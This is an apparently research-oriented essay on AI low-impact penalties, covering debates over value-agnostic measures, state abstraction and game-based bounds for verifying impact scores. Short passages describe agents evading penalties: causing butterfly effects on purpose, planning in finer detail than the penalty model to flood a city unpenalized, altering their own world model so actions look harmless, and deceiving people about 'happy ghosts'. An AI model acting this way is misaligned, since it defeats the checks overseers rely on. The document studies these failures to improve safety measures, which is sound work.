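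Klassen, McIlraith and Muise write in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that people who build a planning model by hand often develop it together with the goal, so its actions may have only the effects that matter for that goal. A learned general-purpose model could have a much larger vocabulary, which could let a planner detect side effects that its user never thought of. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner can avoid trapping the animals, or clean up some of the oil, because the model records which cells are contaminated, information the researchers added by hand. They recommend more work on learning effects beyond those relevant to a particular objective, because safety methods will otherwise be inadequate on learned representations.

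## Whose distinctions decide what counts as an option

The exactness results above take a set of labels as given. A bisimulation labelled only with the condition of vase 1 gives an exact score of 0 for breaking vase 2, so the score depends heavily on who chose the labels and why. Researchers who developed these penalties have argued about whether a designer could avoid the choice by finding what they call a value-agnostic measure, which needs no information about what people want.

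### The bucket of water

The standard example against value-agnostic measures comes from *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019). A robot has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the near edge holds water whose salts differ slightly from those in the pool. The fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket in on the way.

In Armstrong's example, whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people care about. If they just want a bucket holding roughly that much water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial purpose, restoring that exact balance takes a lot of difficult work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, they may want those very molecules, which nobody can restore.

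Relative reachability reproduces this if the bucket has four fine states: Original, Remixed (new water with the old salt balance), Pool Water and Empty. Suppose that after the kick the robot needs 5 steps to refill the bucket from the pool and 200 steps to mix the right salts. For each kind of owner, the model has two target blocks, "bucket as it should be" and "anything else". The kick gets the following scores when the baseline is the untouched bucket.

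| The owner cares about | States that count as "as it should be" | Score, no discount | Score, γ_r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Original, Remixed, Pool Water | 0 | 0.02 |
| Salt balance | Original, Remixed | 0 | 0.43 |
| Molecules | Original | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The physics is the same in all three cases. If walking around the bucket instead of kicking it lowers task reward by 0.03 and the penalty strength β is 1, the robot kicks it in the first case and walks around it in the other two.

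### Armstrong's argument step by step

Armstrong's argument has five steps:

1. Taken exactly, nearly every action is irreversible and closes off many possibilities for good.
2. People still call many actions reversible. They mean that someone can bring about a state so similar to the old one that they don't care about the difference.
3. How similar it has to be depends on what people care about, even when the bucket, the pool and the robot are the same.
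4. The robot can't play safe by avoiding every action that would be a large, irreversible loss under some conceivable set of preferences. By step 1 this would rule out every action.
5. The robot therefore has to distinguish the cases in which kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required, and only human preferences distinguish them.

He concludes that any measure of irreversibility or low impact must include some portion of human preferences.

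The dispute was over step 4. Turner replied that not kicking the bucket carries no real risk. Armstrong answered that this is true of the pool, but that sometimes an agent has to kick the equivalent of the bucket. Krakovna pointed out that if the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer can set β low, and the robot will accept the loss. This answers part of step 4, but β only reflects how much the task matters, so it is the same whether the bucket holds pool water or the husband's bathwater.

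Krakovna proposed accounting for the contents of the bucket by putting weights on the target states or on the auxiliary rewards. She added that the designer might not need to ask anyone for these weights, because an agent can infer some preferences from the state in which it finds the world. For example, if a labelled bucket of bathwater has been on a shelf for years, someone probably meant to keep it. Armstrong replied that they were then in full agreement. He wrote that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

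The argument therefore proves only that a formula that doesn't depend on people's preferences must give the same score to two situations that differ only in those preferences. It doesn't prove that a designer has to write the preferences down, because people and their habits are part of the world that the agent models.

### Krakovna's invariance claim

If preferences have to come in somewhere, the natural place is the choice of abstraction. Krakovna worked this out in an online discussion with Turner and Shah, using a hierarchy of four levels, each a function of the one before:

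- microstates, the full physical configuration, down to the quarks;
- observations, such as the pixels from the agent's camera;
- the state representation, which merges observations into macrostates (blocks, in the terms used here);
- features, which describe each macrostate by several variables, such as the colour of a vase.

The agent computes its impact score on macrostates. Krakovna considers every representation that is consistent with the true reward function, meaning that it never merges two microstates that people value differently. An impact measure is representation-invariant if it gives the same scores in all of these representations. She excludes inconsistent representations because they include the one-block model, in which every score is 0.

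Let R* be the coarsest consistent representation, the one that merges everything people value equally. Krakovna claims that attainable utility, and relative reachability with sets of states as targets, are representation-invariant if and only if the designer defines them over R*. In her example of the green and blue vases, R* groups all intact vases together if nobody cares about colour.

The "only if" half holds in a loose sense, because a measure that uses a distinction missing from R* can't give the same scores in R*, which is itself one of the consistent representations. But a measure that ignores some of the distinctions in R* is also invariant. For example, relative reachability with "any state at all" as its only target is invariant because it gives 0 everywhere. Invariance therefore keeps irrelevant detail from changing a score, but it doesn't ensure that the score includes what matters.

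The "if" half fails as stated. The vase that can be taken apart, with the states Intact, Taken Apart and Smashed, is a counterexample. Suppose people value an intact vase at 1 per step and a broken one at 0, whether or not all the pieces are there. R* then has two blocks, Intact and Broken, and the three-state model is also consistent with the reward. If both models use the two blocks as targets, taking the vase apart scores 0 and smashing it scores 1/2 in the three-state model. The two-state model, as before, has to give both actions the same score, so two models that are both consistent with the reward disagree.

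Attainable utility has the same problem. With a discount of 0.99 and the true reward as the auxiliary reward, the agent can still collect a discounted reward of 100 from Intact, 99 from Taken Apart and 0 from Smashed. A two-state model that merges Taken Apart and Smashed gives them both the same value.

People value a mendable vase more than a shattered one only because they want a whole vase later. Reward is assigned to the state as it is now, so the two broken vases differ in the reward that can follow. A designer could add a bonus for mendable vases by hand, but would then have to work out the consequences of every state in advance, which is what the transition model is for.

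The fix is to require that a consistent representation also be a bisimulation with the true reward as its label. All such representations agree on the reachability of every block of R*, by the same induction as before, and therefore on the score. Preferences determine which targets to count, but the model may need more states than targets to count them correctly, because it must also capture the dynamics. In the vase example, the targets can still be the two blocks of R*, but the coarsest such representation has three states.

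### The bucket and the reactor

A variation on the bucket example shows how easily merging states by reward can go wrong. Donald Hobson, replying to Armstrong, supposed that the water will go into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are slightly off, and that no human will notice that the robot has tipped out and refilled the bucket. Nobody cares about the salts for their own sake, so a bucket with the right salts and one with the wrong salts have equal reward while beside the pool, and R* merges them.

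Suppose the model keeps the salts separate and simulates the world, with the agent idle, until after someone has used the water. The reactor is running if the robot left the bucket alone, but has exploded if the robot kicked and refilled it. With the two targets "no explosion" and "explosion", the kick gets a penalty of 1/2. A model that merges the two buckets predicts the same future for both, so it can't give the kick a higher penalty than leaving the bucket alone.

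Hobson drew a different lesson, that the designer might not need human judgement. He suggested that people count two states as different when the difference will have large consequences, and that physics can supply the list of states worth distinguishing. His test is how long a description stays useful for prediction. The total energy of an isolated solar system is a perfect description because it never changes. The positions and velocities of its few massive bodies are a good one, and those of random dust specks are worse. A hash of every object's position, to the nearest nanometre, is useless within a second.

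The robot then gets one hour to act and one hour to undo the action. An action counts as reversible if, at the end, all the good descriptions could be roughly the same as if the robot had done nothing. Many good descriptions include whether a reactor has exploded, but none include the swirls in a swimming pool. The robot may therefore tip an ordinary bucket but not the reactor's.

Armstrong objected that human ideas of "similar enough" don't match physical ones. If any liquid will do, people would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, even though the physical change is large, but they would accept no substitute for the husband's bathwater. Hobson's criterion handles the reactor well because it is based on the dynamics. It can't protect the bathwater if the widow never learns of the swap, because nothing else in the world depends on which molecules are in the bucket.

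Hobson also suggested that the robot shouldn't knowingly affect large amounts of energy. That would stop it from launching nuclear weapons, but not from overwriting the only copy of a manuscript, which takes almost no energy. Measuring an effect by physical size can also exaggerate it. *Low impact agency* repeats a case of Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

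Michael Cohen, another commenter on Armstrong's post, argued that attainable utility might rank buckets sensibly without any information about preferences. For most reward functions that use the salt mixture, the loss is about the cost of making it again, so the penalty is larger for more expensive mixtures. This seems right for industrial goods, where replacement cost is a fair guide to importance. By the same reasoning, the penalty for losing the bathwater would be about the cost of running another bath.

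### Turner's case against world states

Turner answered Armstrong's bucket example by arguing that Armstrong had the wrong frame, a view he developed in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), published under his username. The essay builds on the view behind his painted wall example, that impact is a change in someone's ability to get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world's state enormously but matter to no one. A $20,000 bonus feels equally important to people whether or not they know what matter consists of, so he infers that the feeling doesn't depend on a particular description of the world.

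This explains well why people find things impactful, but it still needs an abstraction. Turner himself notes that a person's ontology (the kinds of things their model of the world contains) can't have just one state for everything. Any ontology will do, he says, if it can represent what the person cares about. This is close to Krakovna's requirement that a representation be consistent with the true reward.

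Issa Rice argued that to judge impact in Turner's sense, an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and the ontology humans use. John Wentworth observed that a utility function applies to variables in the agent's world model, which needn't correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. An agent that protects their ability to believe the ghosts are happy has a reason to deceive them, and it is unclear what it would mean to protect their ability to make the ghosts actually happy.

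Turner replied to Rice that his own theory only describes what people find impactful, and that an agent doesn't have to compute it. His penalty concerns only the agent's own abilities. Matthew Barnett added that errors in the penalty's auxiliary rewards should do less harm than slight errors in a reward function that an agent maximizes.

Rewards defined on observations also need a model that keeps track of the salts in the water. Turner defined rewards on sensory inputs for agents that don't observe the whole state, and said that there was then no need to think about molecules or ontologies. But a robot with only a camera gets the same image from a bucket of pool water and a bucket of reactor water. If its rewards depend on one image at a time, swapping the two incurs no penalty until the explosion appears in an image, which is too late unless the robot's model could predict the explosion.

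### Irrelevant factors and butterfly effects

In 2019, the first worry Krakovna listed about impact measures was irrelevant factors. She expected that in the real world, things humans don't care about, such as heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules, would dominate a value-agnostic score. She expected the same swamping with random auxiliary rewards. Weak sensors would help only up to a point. People can't see poisonous gas, for example, so a designer wouldn't want to limit an agent to human perception.

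Butterfly effects are a separate problem. Taking a different route to work may change who meets whom, and eventually which people are born, so if every effect counts, no action has low impact. People handle this by counting only the effects that someone could easily have predicted. Krakovna worried that an agent that isn't penalized for butterfly effects might cause them deliberately.

How a world model describes the air can determine whether a reachability penalty counts an elbow twitch as a loss. Suppose a storm next month will either flood a city permanently or miss it, and the agent has one chance to twitch its elbow now. In a model that merges all detailed states of the air, the flood has probability 1/100 whether or not the agent twitches. The targets "city standing next month" and "city flooded next month" are as reachable after the twitch as without it, so the twitch scores 0. In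 a model detailed enough to follow the air, suppose the city stays dry if the agent keeps still and floods if it twitches. The twitch then makes "city standing next month" unreachable, which is one of the two targets, so it scores 1/2.

A score of 0 is reasonable for an agent that can't predict the storm, because its twitch is as likely to prevent a flood as to cause one. Hobson made the same point about hurricanes, and said that the robot must not twitch if it has worked out how to cause one. The danger arises when an agent plans with the detailed model but its penalties are computed in the merged one, because it can then flood the city without being penalized. The penalty therefore needs a model that represents whatever the agent can control in at least as much detail as the planning model does.

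Krakovna considered limiting the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, but that would also make it less useful. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, she suggested instead rewarding the agent for acting in ways that humans can understand. If the agent served Charlie apricots when Charlie wanted biscuits, because this would eventually change how Charlie votes, nobody could follow its reasons. She wasn't sure this approach would work, and said that the field lacks a good definition of butterfly effects.

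### How much has to come from people

By 2021 Krakovna had largely conceded Armstrong's point. She told AXRP that a useful, value-agnostic impact measure is probably impossible, and credited Shah with the argument. She thought this didn't matter much, because the relevant test is whether an impact measure needs less human input than learning human values in general. She wanted the coarsest state representation that still captures differences in the human reward function, and hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features along the way. She had not tried to implement this. Given the mendable vase, the representation should also be no coarser than the dynamics allow.

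Others doubted that the saving would be large. Shah wrote in 2019 that it is hard to combine objectivity (no dependence on human values), safety (no catastrophes) and usefulness. He thought work on impact measures had pursued the first two and neglected the third. Filan argued that turning on any computer that does something important will change the weather, people's schedules and which children are born. He suspected a working measure would need a representation very close to the one humans use to judge outcomes, and that anyone who had built that representation could learn values directly and drop the impact measure. He called this an impression, not a settled belief. The commenter Vaniver agreed that solving impact separately doesn't bring the larger problem much closer, but he credited relative reachability with making it clear to him how value-laden the description of states has to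 be. It also suggests asking people how different two situations are, instead of which one is better.

That question may well be easier. According to *Low impact agency*, an impact measure has to be accurate mainly for small effects, where the agent is supposed to stay. Errors that overstate impact only make the agent more cautious. People also agree more about how large an effect is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people still disagree about impact, the paper suggests a conservative rule of using the highest impact that any person would assign.

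The bucket example shows why it matters whether such a rule scores people's distinctions before or after combining them. Suppose the three kinds of owner from the table share one bucket, and there is no discount. Scored separately, the kick gets 0, 0 and 1/2, so the highest score is 1/2. A designer might instead put everyone's distinctions into a single model, with Original, Remixed, Pool Water and Empty as four equally weighted targets. The kick then loses one target of four and scores 1/4, so including the other owners' distinctions halves the score for the widow's loss. Taking the highest of the separate scores avoids this, but as the number of people grows, it brings the agent closer to Armstrong's robot, which can't do anything because somebody might mind.

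In the discussion of Armstrong's later post *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* (2021), Shah accepted that words like "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values. He called this a very weak conclusion because any very capable AI will contain information about human values anyway. He said GPT-3 already did, possibly more than he had himself. He seems right that the AI will have the knowledge. A language model can usually identify a late husband's bathwater as irreplaceable, but somebody still has to connect that knowledge to the states over which the penalty is computed.

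Turner and Krakovna, the researchers behind the main penalties, have since stopped working on them. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner called attainable utility preservation "pointless for AGI alignment", though he still thought he had correctly identified what people mean by impact. Krakovna replied that she had moved on too, and that impact measures were not very useful for alignment except for clearing up confusion. In October 2024, Turner was slightly more positive, writing that the penalty might one day help get language-model agents to check with their users before highly impactful actions, or that asking the agents to do so might be enough.

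### When the distinctions change

Armstrong later studied what happens to human concepts when an AI's world model changes, a problem he calls model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described extending concepts across such changes as the very centre of alignment.

Kaj Sotala gave a legal example in a comment on Turner's essay. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. Nobody needed to distinguish low airspace from high until aeroplanes arrived. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Flying was a new action with different consequences for two situations that had shared a block. A bisimulation must hold for every action, so an abstraction that was exact can stop being exact when an agent learns a new skill, even if nobody's preferences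 change.

*Low impact agency* describes two risks that arise when an agent's world model changes. The agent's idea of low impact may diverge from the human one, or the agent may alter its own model so that its actions look harmless. The paper found little research on either risk.

Armstrong's own experiments use images. In one data set, each image shows one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. Humans see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would distinguish the two classes equally well. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one would show the system that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. Images that mix the left and right halves of digits would instead show that the halves can vary separately. How a concept can be extended therefore depends partly on the data and partly on which features people consider important.

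The same would apply to a robot that learns about buckets. If every full bucket in its training data also had the right salts, the data would not separate quantity from salt balance, and one block would fit all of it. Examples of full buckets with the wrong salts would show that the two can differ, but not which of them the owner wants back.

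## Bounds on the score when the abstraction is inexact

Once people have settled which distinctions matter, the model must still represent the reachability of each target block correctly. A bisimulation preserves reachability exactly, but in a detailed world it may merge hardly any states. A designer can instead merge more states than a bisimulation allows and compute upper and lower bounds on the score.

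### Why one-sided abstraction is not enough

The standard abstraction in verification uses optimistic transitions, which keep every real path but may add false ones. Kupferschmid and Wehrle use such models in *Abstractions and Pattern Databases* to look for errors in concurrent systems. As in planning, abstract distances never exceed the real ones. A shorter distance means a higher discounted reachability, so the model gives an upper bound on reachability but no lower bound.

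An upper bound on reachability can prove that something can't happen, but it can't prove that an agent can still do something. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives the example of a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. In a coarse model, the counter can reach 0 in exactly three steps, but that path doesn't exist in a finer model.

Impact penalties depend on what the agent can still do. Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, describe a similar requirement for an aircraft's landing gear, in an example inspired by a bug they found in a machine-code program. If the aircraft loses power in flight with the gear retracted, the gear controller restarts and enters a state where it can't extend the gear until someone turns the controller off and on again. To rule this out, an engineer has to show that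 the system can reach a state with the gear extended from every state it can get into, which is an undiscounted reachability requirement with a single target. According to Onderka and Ratschan, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the best-known method for improving one-sided abstractions, can't check this requirement.

### Bounds on a difference

Suppose L(x;y) and U(x;y) are a lower and an upper bound on the reachability R(x;y), and w_y is the weight of target y. Then

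d(current; baseline) ≤ Σ_y w_y max(U(baseline;y) − L(current;y), 0).

Each term can only grow if the first reachability rises or the second one falls, so the sum on the right is at least as large as the true score. Exchanging the two kinds of bound gives a lower limit on the score:

d(current; baseline) ≥ Σ_y w_y max(L(baseline;y) − U(current;y), 0).

Both limits matter in the earlier example, where someone has taken a vase apart to clean it and the agent throws the pieces out. The baseline is in Broken, and Intact may or may not be reachable from there. With equal weights, the score over Intact, Broken and Gone therefore lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The true block score is 2/3 if the pieces were complete and 1/3 if some were already missing, so no calculation on this model could give a narrower range.

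The attainable-utility penalty counts changes in both directions, so its upper bound has to allow for both. If L_i and U_i bound the attainable utility Q_i, then

|Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| ≤ max(U_i(s,a) − L_i(s,∅), U_i(s,∅) − L_i(s,a)).

The designer adds these up over the auxiliary rewards. If the designer then normalizes by the sum of the no-op values, the divisor has to be the sum of their lower bounds for the bound to stay valid. The same formula works for a penalty that compares the values of two states. For example, suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 per step for an intact vase, with a discount of 0.99. An intact vase has a value of 100, and a vase in Broken has a value between 0 and 99, so the penalty for breaking it is between 1 and 100. The true penalty is 1 for taking the vase apart and 100 for smashing it.

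The future-task measure F is easier to bound, because it rewards what the agent can still do and subtracts nothing. In a deterministic world,

F(current; baseline) ≥ Σ_g w_g min(L(current;g), L(baseline;g)),

so a guarantee that the future-task value is at least c needs lower bounds only. If the model involves chance, the two hypothetical agents make separate attempts, and the product L(current;g) · L(baseline;g) replaces the minimum. The product is a valid lower bound because the later of two arrivals never takes more steps than the two journeys added together.

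A floor under F is a weaker guarantee, however. If somebody else smashed the vase before the agent arrived, F is low whatever the agent does, and an agent that touched nothing could fail the test. Turning the floor into a limit on relative reachability requires the upper bound again, since d is the baseline's average reachability minus F. Without any upper bound, the verifier can still conclude that d ≤ 1 − c, because reachability never exceeds 1.

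### Computing both bounds from one merging

If actions are deterministic, a model that contains both optimistic and pessimistic transitions gives both bounds. The agent can get back to Intact if there is a path of pessimistic transitions, and it cannot if there is no path of optimistic transitions. Otherwise, it is unknown whether the agent can get back. Researchers call this three-valued abstraction.

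For models with chance, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, turned the merged model into a game with two players. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, added a method for refining it. Each turn has three steps:

1. Player 1 picks a fine state from the current block.
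2. Player 2 picks one of the actions available in that fine state.
3. Chance picks the next block, with the probabilities that this action has in that fine state.

Player 2 is the agent, and Player 1 stands for everything that the merging left out. The agent's best probability of reaching the target is L if Player 1 tries to prevent it and U if Player 1 helps. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that the true maximum reachability lies between L and U for every fine state in the block.

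They prove the same for the expected reward that an agent collects before it reaches a target. This covers attainable utility, because discounting by γ is equivalent to stopping the process with probability 1 − γ after each step. Rewards may differ within a block, because Player 1's choice of fine state also determines the reward. The game can therefore handle random auxiliary rewards, which rule out exact merging.

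The players need to be separate because, if one player made both choices, the lower bound would cover an agent that has a way back but doesn't take it, and L would be 0 for nearly every target. In an example from Kattenbelt and colleagues, the minimum probability of reaching a certain state is 0.15. The game gives bounds of 0 and 0.5, while the single-player version gives 0 and 1.

The order of the moves matters. In the earlier example of vases with screws or pegs, the pessimistic model contains no path back to an intact vase. In the game, Player 1 first chooses the kind of vase, and the agent then picks the right repair, so L is 1 and taking the vase apart scores 0. That score is correct for an agent that can look at the pieces.

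The game can still count a state as lost when the agent can reach it. Suppose that reassembling a vase takes two steps, and that the model puts the loose pieces and the half-assembled vase in the same block. After every step, Player 1 can choose the loose pieces again, so the agent never finishes the repair in the game. L is then 0, although the agent could always have repaired the vase.

Interval models are a simpler alternative. For each action and each pair of blocks, they record the lowest and highest probability of moving from a member of the first block to the second. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compares them with games and with averaged models built from the same blocks. In its example, an action leads from one member of a block to state s with probability 0.1 and to the block {t, u} with probability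 0.9. From the other member, it always leads to {t, u}. The interval model records 0 to 0.1 for s and 0.9 to 1 for {t, u}, while the game keeps the two cases as separate choices for Player 1.

An interval model doesn't record which probabilities belong to the same fine state. In the example with screws and pegs, "screw together" succeeds with a probability between 0 and 1, and so does "peg together". The model's worst case is that both fail, although they never both fail on the same vase. The lower bound on getting back to Intact is then 0, and taking the vase apart scores up to 1/2 instead of 0.

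Schmidt and colleagues prove that interval and game bounds always contain the true value, but that an averaged model does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, the true maximum reachability is 0.6. The averaged model gives 0.5 under one way of merging states and 1 under another, where the agent can repeat an action until it works. In their experiments, the game's bounds were usually tighter than the interval model's, and its lower and upper bounds were often equal. Averaged models often led to nearly optimal policies, but some were badly wrong, and nothing in the output showed it.

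### The merged vase

The merged model of the vase that comes apart has two blocks, Intact and Broken, with weight 1/2 each and no discount. The baseline is Intact, from which the agent can certainly reach both blocks. After it breaks the vase, it is in Broken, so it has certainly reached Broken. Its reachability of Intact has L = 0, because Player 1 can choose Smashed, and U = 1, because Player 1 can choose Taken Apart. The limits are

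- upper: 1/2 · (1 − 0) + 1/2 · (1 − 1) = 1/2
- lower: 1/2 · (1 − 1) + 1/2 · (1 − 1) = 0.

The score is between 0 and 1/2 for both smashing the vase and taking it apart. The true block score is 0 for one action and 1/2 for the other.

The upper limit of 1/2 applies only to the score over the two blocks. The score over the three fine states is 2/3 for smashing, because it also counts the loss of Taken Apart. To limit the fine score, the designer has to use the three fine states as targets. The merged model has no useful lower bound for reaching a particular member of Broken, so the only limit left is 2/3, the highest score possible in any three-state model.

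The formulas also treat the baseline and the current state as unrelated, which can make the upper bound too high. Suppose the vase was already broken and the agent has only waited. The baseline and the current state are then the same fine state, so the real score is 0. The merged model places both in Broken, with U = 1 and L = 0 for reaching Intact, so the upper bound is 1/2. The verifier can fix this case by recording whether the two states are still identical and scoring 0 as long as they are. To catch every such case, it would have to track the two states as a pair, which roughly squares the number of fine states.

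Tools that compare two probabilities in one calculation are fairly new. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, call the subject understudied. Their algorithm checks weighted sums of reachability probabilities, with positive and negative weights, without building a model of pairs. They test it on a method for getting a fair coin from biased bits. A computer draws two bits, uses the first if they differ and otherwise tries again. The algorithm shows that if each bit is 0 with an unknown probability between 0.59 and 0.61, the two outcomes may not be equally likely, but their probabilities differ by at most 0.05.

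Relative reachability falls outside their class of problems. The claim that little is lost means that for every policy from the baseline, some policy from the current state does nearly as well, and their method doesn't cover claims that mix "every" and "some". A verifier can still compute relative reachability, because each reachability in the formula has its own best policy and can be computed separately. Their method suits a specification like the one in Ammann's programme thesis, which caps the probability of a harm relative to inaction. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several comparisons that must hold together, which would allow a separate cap for each kind of harm.

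### Splitting the block with the widest gap

If the range is too wide to be useful, the designer can split a block and recompute the range. In the classic version of this loop, a model checker searches the abstract model for a path that violates the requirement, then checks whether the path exists in the real system. Tian and Duan (2011), in *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking*, describe how to find the block responsible for a false path. In such a block, no fine state through which the path can enter is connected to one through which it can leave. On the false path "smash, then reassemble", the vase enters Broken as Smashed but could leave only as Taken Apart, so separating these two states removes the path.

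This procedure lowers an upper bound on reachability that is too high. When an impact score is too high because L is too low, there is no path to examine, because the model lacks a guaranteed way back. Kattenbelt and colleagues instead compare the fine states that Player 1 picks when helping the agent with those it picks when opposing it. Where the choices differ, they split the block into the states picked for one purpose, the states picked for the other, and the rest. They prove that the choices always differ in some block if any gap between the bounds remains.

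For an impact score, one round of the loop looks like this:

1. For each target, compute L and U from every block.
2. Find the pairs of baseline block and current block that the policy might bring about, using optimistic transitions, and take the pair with the highest upper bound.
3. If that bound is at most c, stop, since the proof is complete. If the lower bound for a pair that really occurs is above c, stop as well, since the claim is false.
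4. Otherwise choose the target that contributes most to the width of the range, find the block with the widest gap U − L for that target, split it, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the agent can also sweep the pieces of a broken vase into a bag and tip them out again. The model has three blocks, Intact, Broken and Bagged, which are also the targets, with weight 1/3 each. Broken and Bagged each have two members, one with all the pieces and one with some missing. The agent smashes the vase and bags what is left.

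- At the start, the reachability of Intact is between 0 and 1 from both Broken and Bagged. The score is between 0 and 1/3.
- Splitting Broken makes the reachability of Intact exactly 1 when the pieces are complete and exactly 0 when they aren't. From Bagged it is still between 0 and 1, so the score stays between 0 and 1/3.
- Splitting Bagged makes everything exact. The score is 1/3 for the agent that smashed the vase, and would be 0 if it had taken the vase apart before bagging it.

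Splitting Bagged first would have gained nothing in that round, because both kinds of bag lead to the same Broken block. Without a discount, the gaps at the two blocks are equally wide, so the rule in step 4 doesn't determine which one to split. With a discount, the rule never picks a block whose members all behave alike, because the gap there is at most γ_r times the widest gap among the blocks that follow. With γ_r = 0.99, the gap is 0.99 at Broken and about 0.98 at Bagged.

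If the model is finite, the loop ends at the latest when each block contains a single state. Kattenbelt and colleagues show that their method never separates bisimilar states if the first partition keeps them together. In that case, the loop never needs a partition finer than the coarsest bisimulation, and it may stop much earlier.

### When a finer model proves less

Not every method gives tighter bounds when the model is finer. Onderka and Ratschan review a line of three-valued methods in which refinement could make a proved property unprovable. The pessimistic rule causes this when the designer splits the block that a transition leads to.

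For example, suppose the agent puts an intact vase from the table into a box. When the agent unpacks the box, the vase ends up on the left or right end of a shelf, depending on which way the box faces. The model doesn't record the box's direction, but the agent can move the vase back to the table from either end. With the blocks Table, Boxed and Shelf, every member of Boxed leads to Shelf and every member of Shelf leads to Table, so both transitions are pessimistic. The agent has lost nothing, and the upper bound on the score is 0.

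Suppose we split Shelf into its two ends and keep the original three targets. Some boxes open onto the left end and others onto the right, so no pessimistic transition leads from Boxed to either end. L falls to 0 for both Shelf and Table, and the upper bound on the score rises from 0 to 2/3, even though the real system hasn't changed and the new model is more detailed.

Some later methods fix this example by allowing a pessimistic transition to lead to a set of blocks, here "left end or right end". Onderka and Ratschan avoid the issue by splitting the system's inputs instead of its states. They run the system forward from its starting state with unknown inputs and split an input into cases only where the proof requires it. In the landing gear example, splitting one input was enough to find the bug, while splitting states took several rounds.

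Interval models can get worse in a similar way. Suppose a thrown box lands on the shelf with probability 0.2 whichever way it faces, and otherwise falls on the floor if it faces one way and into the bin if it faces the other. While Shelf is one block, its probability is exactly 0.2. Now suppose Shelf is split into its two ends, and the end the box lands on depends on the way it faces. The model then has 0 to 0.2 for each end and 0 to 0.8 each for the floor and the bin. These intervals allow 0.8 for the floor and 0.2 for the bin, so the lower bound on reaching the shelf drops to 0.

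The game has neither problem. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that a finer partition never lowers L or raises U, provided the target is a block in both partitions. The result still holds if the designer has since split the target, because the calculation gives every part of it the value 1. With the other methods, the designer can keep the highest L and the lowest U found in any round, because all the bounds hold for the same true reachability. The score's range then never widens, although it may not narrow for several rounds.

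### Fixing the targets before refining

Even with the game, the range can move if the score changes. The basic relative reachability formula has one target per state of the model, so every split adds a target. In the merged vase model, the upper bound for smashing is 1/2. If we split Broken, the same formula gives exactly 2/3, which is above the earlier bound.

A natural remedy is to fix the target weights before refining, which can be done in two ways, only one of which works. The designer can keep the total weight of Broken at 1/2 and divide it equally between its two parts, or keep the original target, "Taken Apart or Smashed", as one target even though the model now has two states for it. The table gives results for both, and for a version that uses the three fine states as targets from the beginning.

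| Targets and weights | Range for smashing, before the split | Score for smashing, after the split |
|---|---|---|
| One per block, equal weights | 0 to 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Broken's weight divided between its parts | 0 to 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Intact and Broken kept as targets, 1/2 each | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three fine states from the start, 1/3 each | 0 to 2/3 | 2/3 |

Dividing the weight fails because an agent that smashes the vase now loses Taken Apart, worth 1/4, as well as Intact, worth 1/2. The old model counted Taken Apart as reached. In the last two rows the new score lies inside the old range. This always happens if the designer fixes both the target sets and their weights, because U then cannot rise and L cannot fall, so no term in the upper bound can grow. Taking the vase apart scores 0 after the split in all four rows.

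Fixed targets also keep the loop from succeeding just by adding targets. Suppose a vase can be smashed but not repaired, the agent can always rearrange the shards, and the verifier must prove that the score is at most 1/10. With two blocks, Intact and Broken, smashing scores 1/2. If each new block becomes a target, splitting Broken into nine arrangements of the shards lowers the score to 1/10, and the loop stops and reports success.

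The drawback of fixing the targets is that someone has to choose them before seeing which distinctions the proof will need. The proof may also need many more states than targets. In the bag example, the final model has five states and still only three targets.

### How much the bounds cost

Bounding an impact score with k targets requires L and U for each target. One calculation gives either bound from every starting block, so each round takes 2k calculations. A model with 1,000 blocks, all of them targets, would require 2,000 calculations per round.

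L is harder to compute than U. Computing U is an ordinary MDP problem because the players cooperate, whereas computing L requires solving a game between opponents. *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024) noted that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for reachability in such games. The usual iterative methods can take exponential time in the worst case but work reasonably well on many practical problems.

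Kattenbelt and colleagues tested their loop on models of network protocols, refining until the bounds for the initial state differed by less than one part in 10,000. A model of how a device chooses its network address shrank from 2,092,513 states to 855 blocks in 128 rounds and 55 minutes. A model of processes agreeing on a random value shrank from 1,257,216 states to 4,144 blocks, but took 1,027 rounds and nine and a half hours. Each run used one target set, whereas an impact score has many, and states that can safely be merged for one target may need to be separated for another. Their prototype built the full model before shrinking it, which is impossible for a household. Later work builds the game from a description of the system instead.

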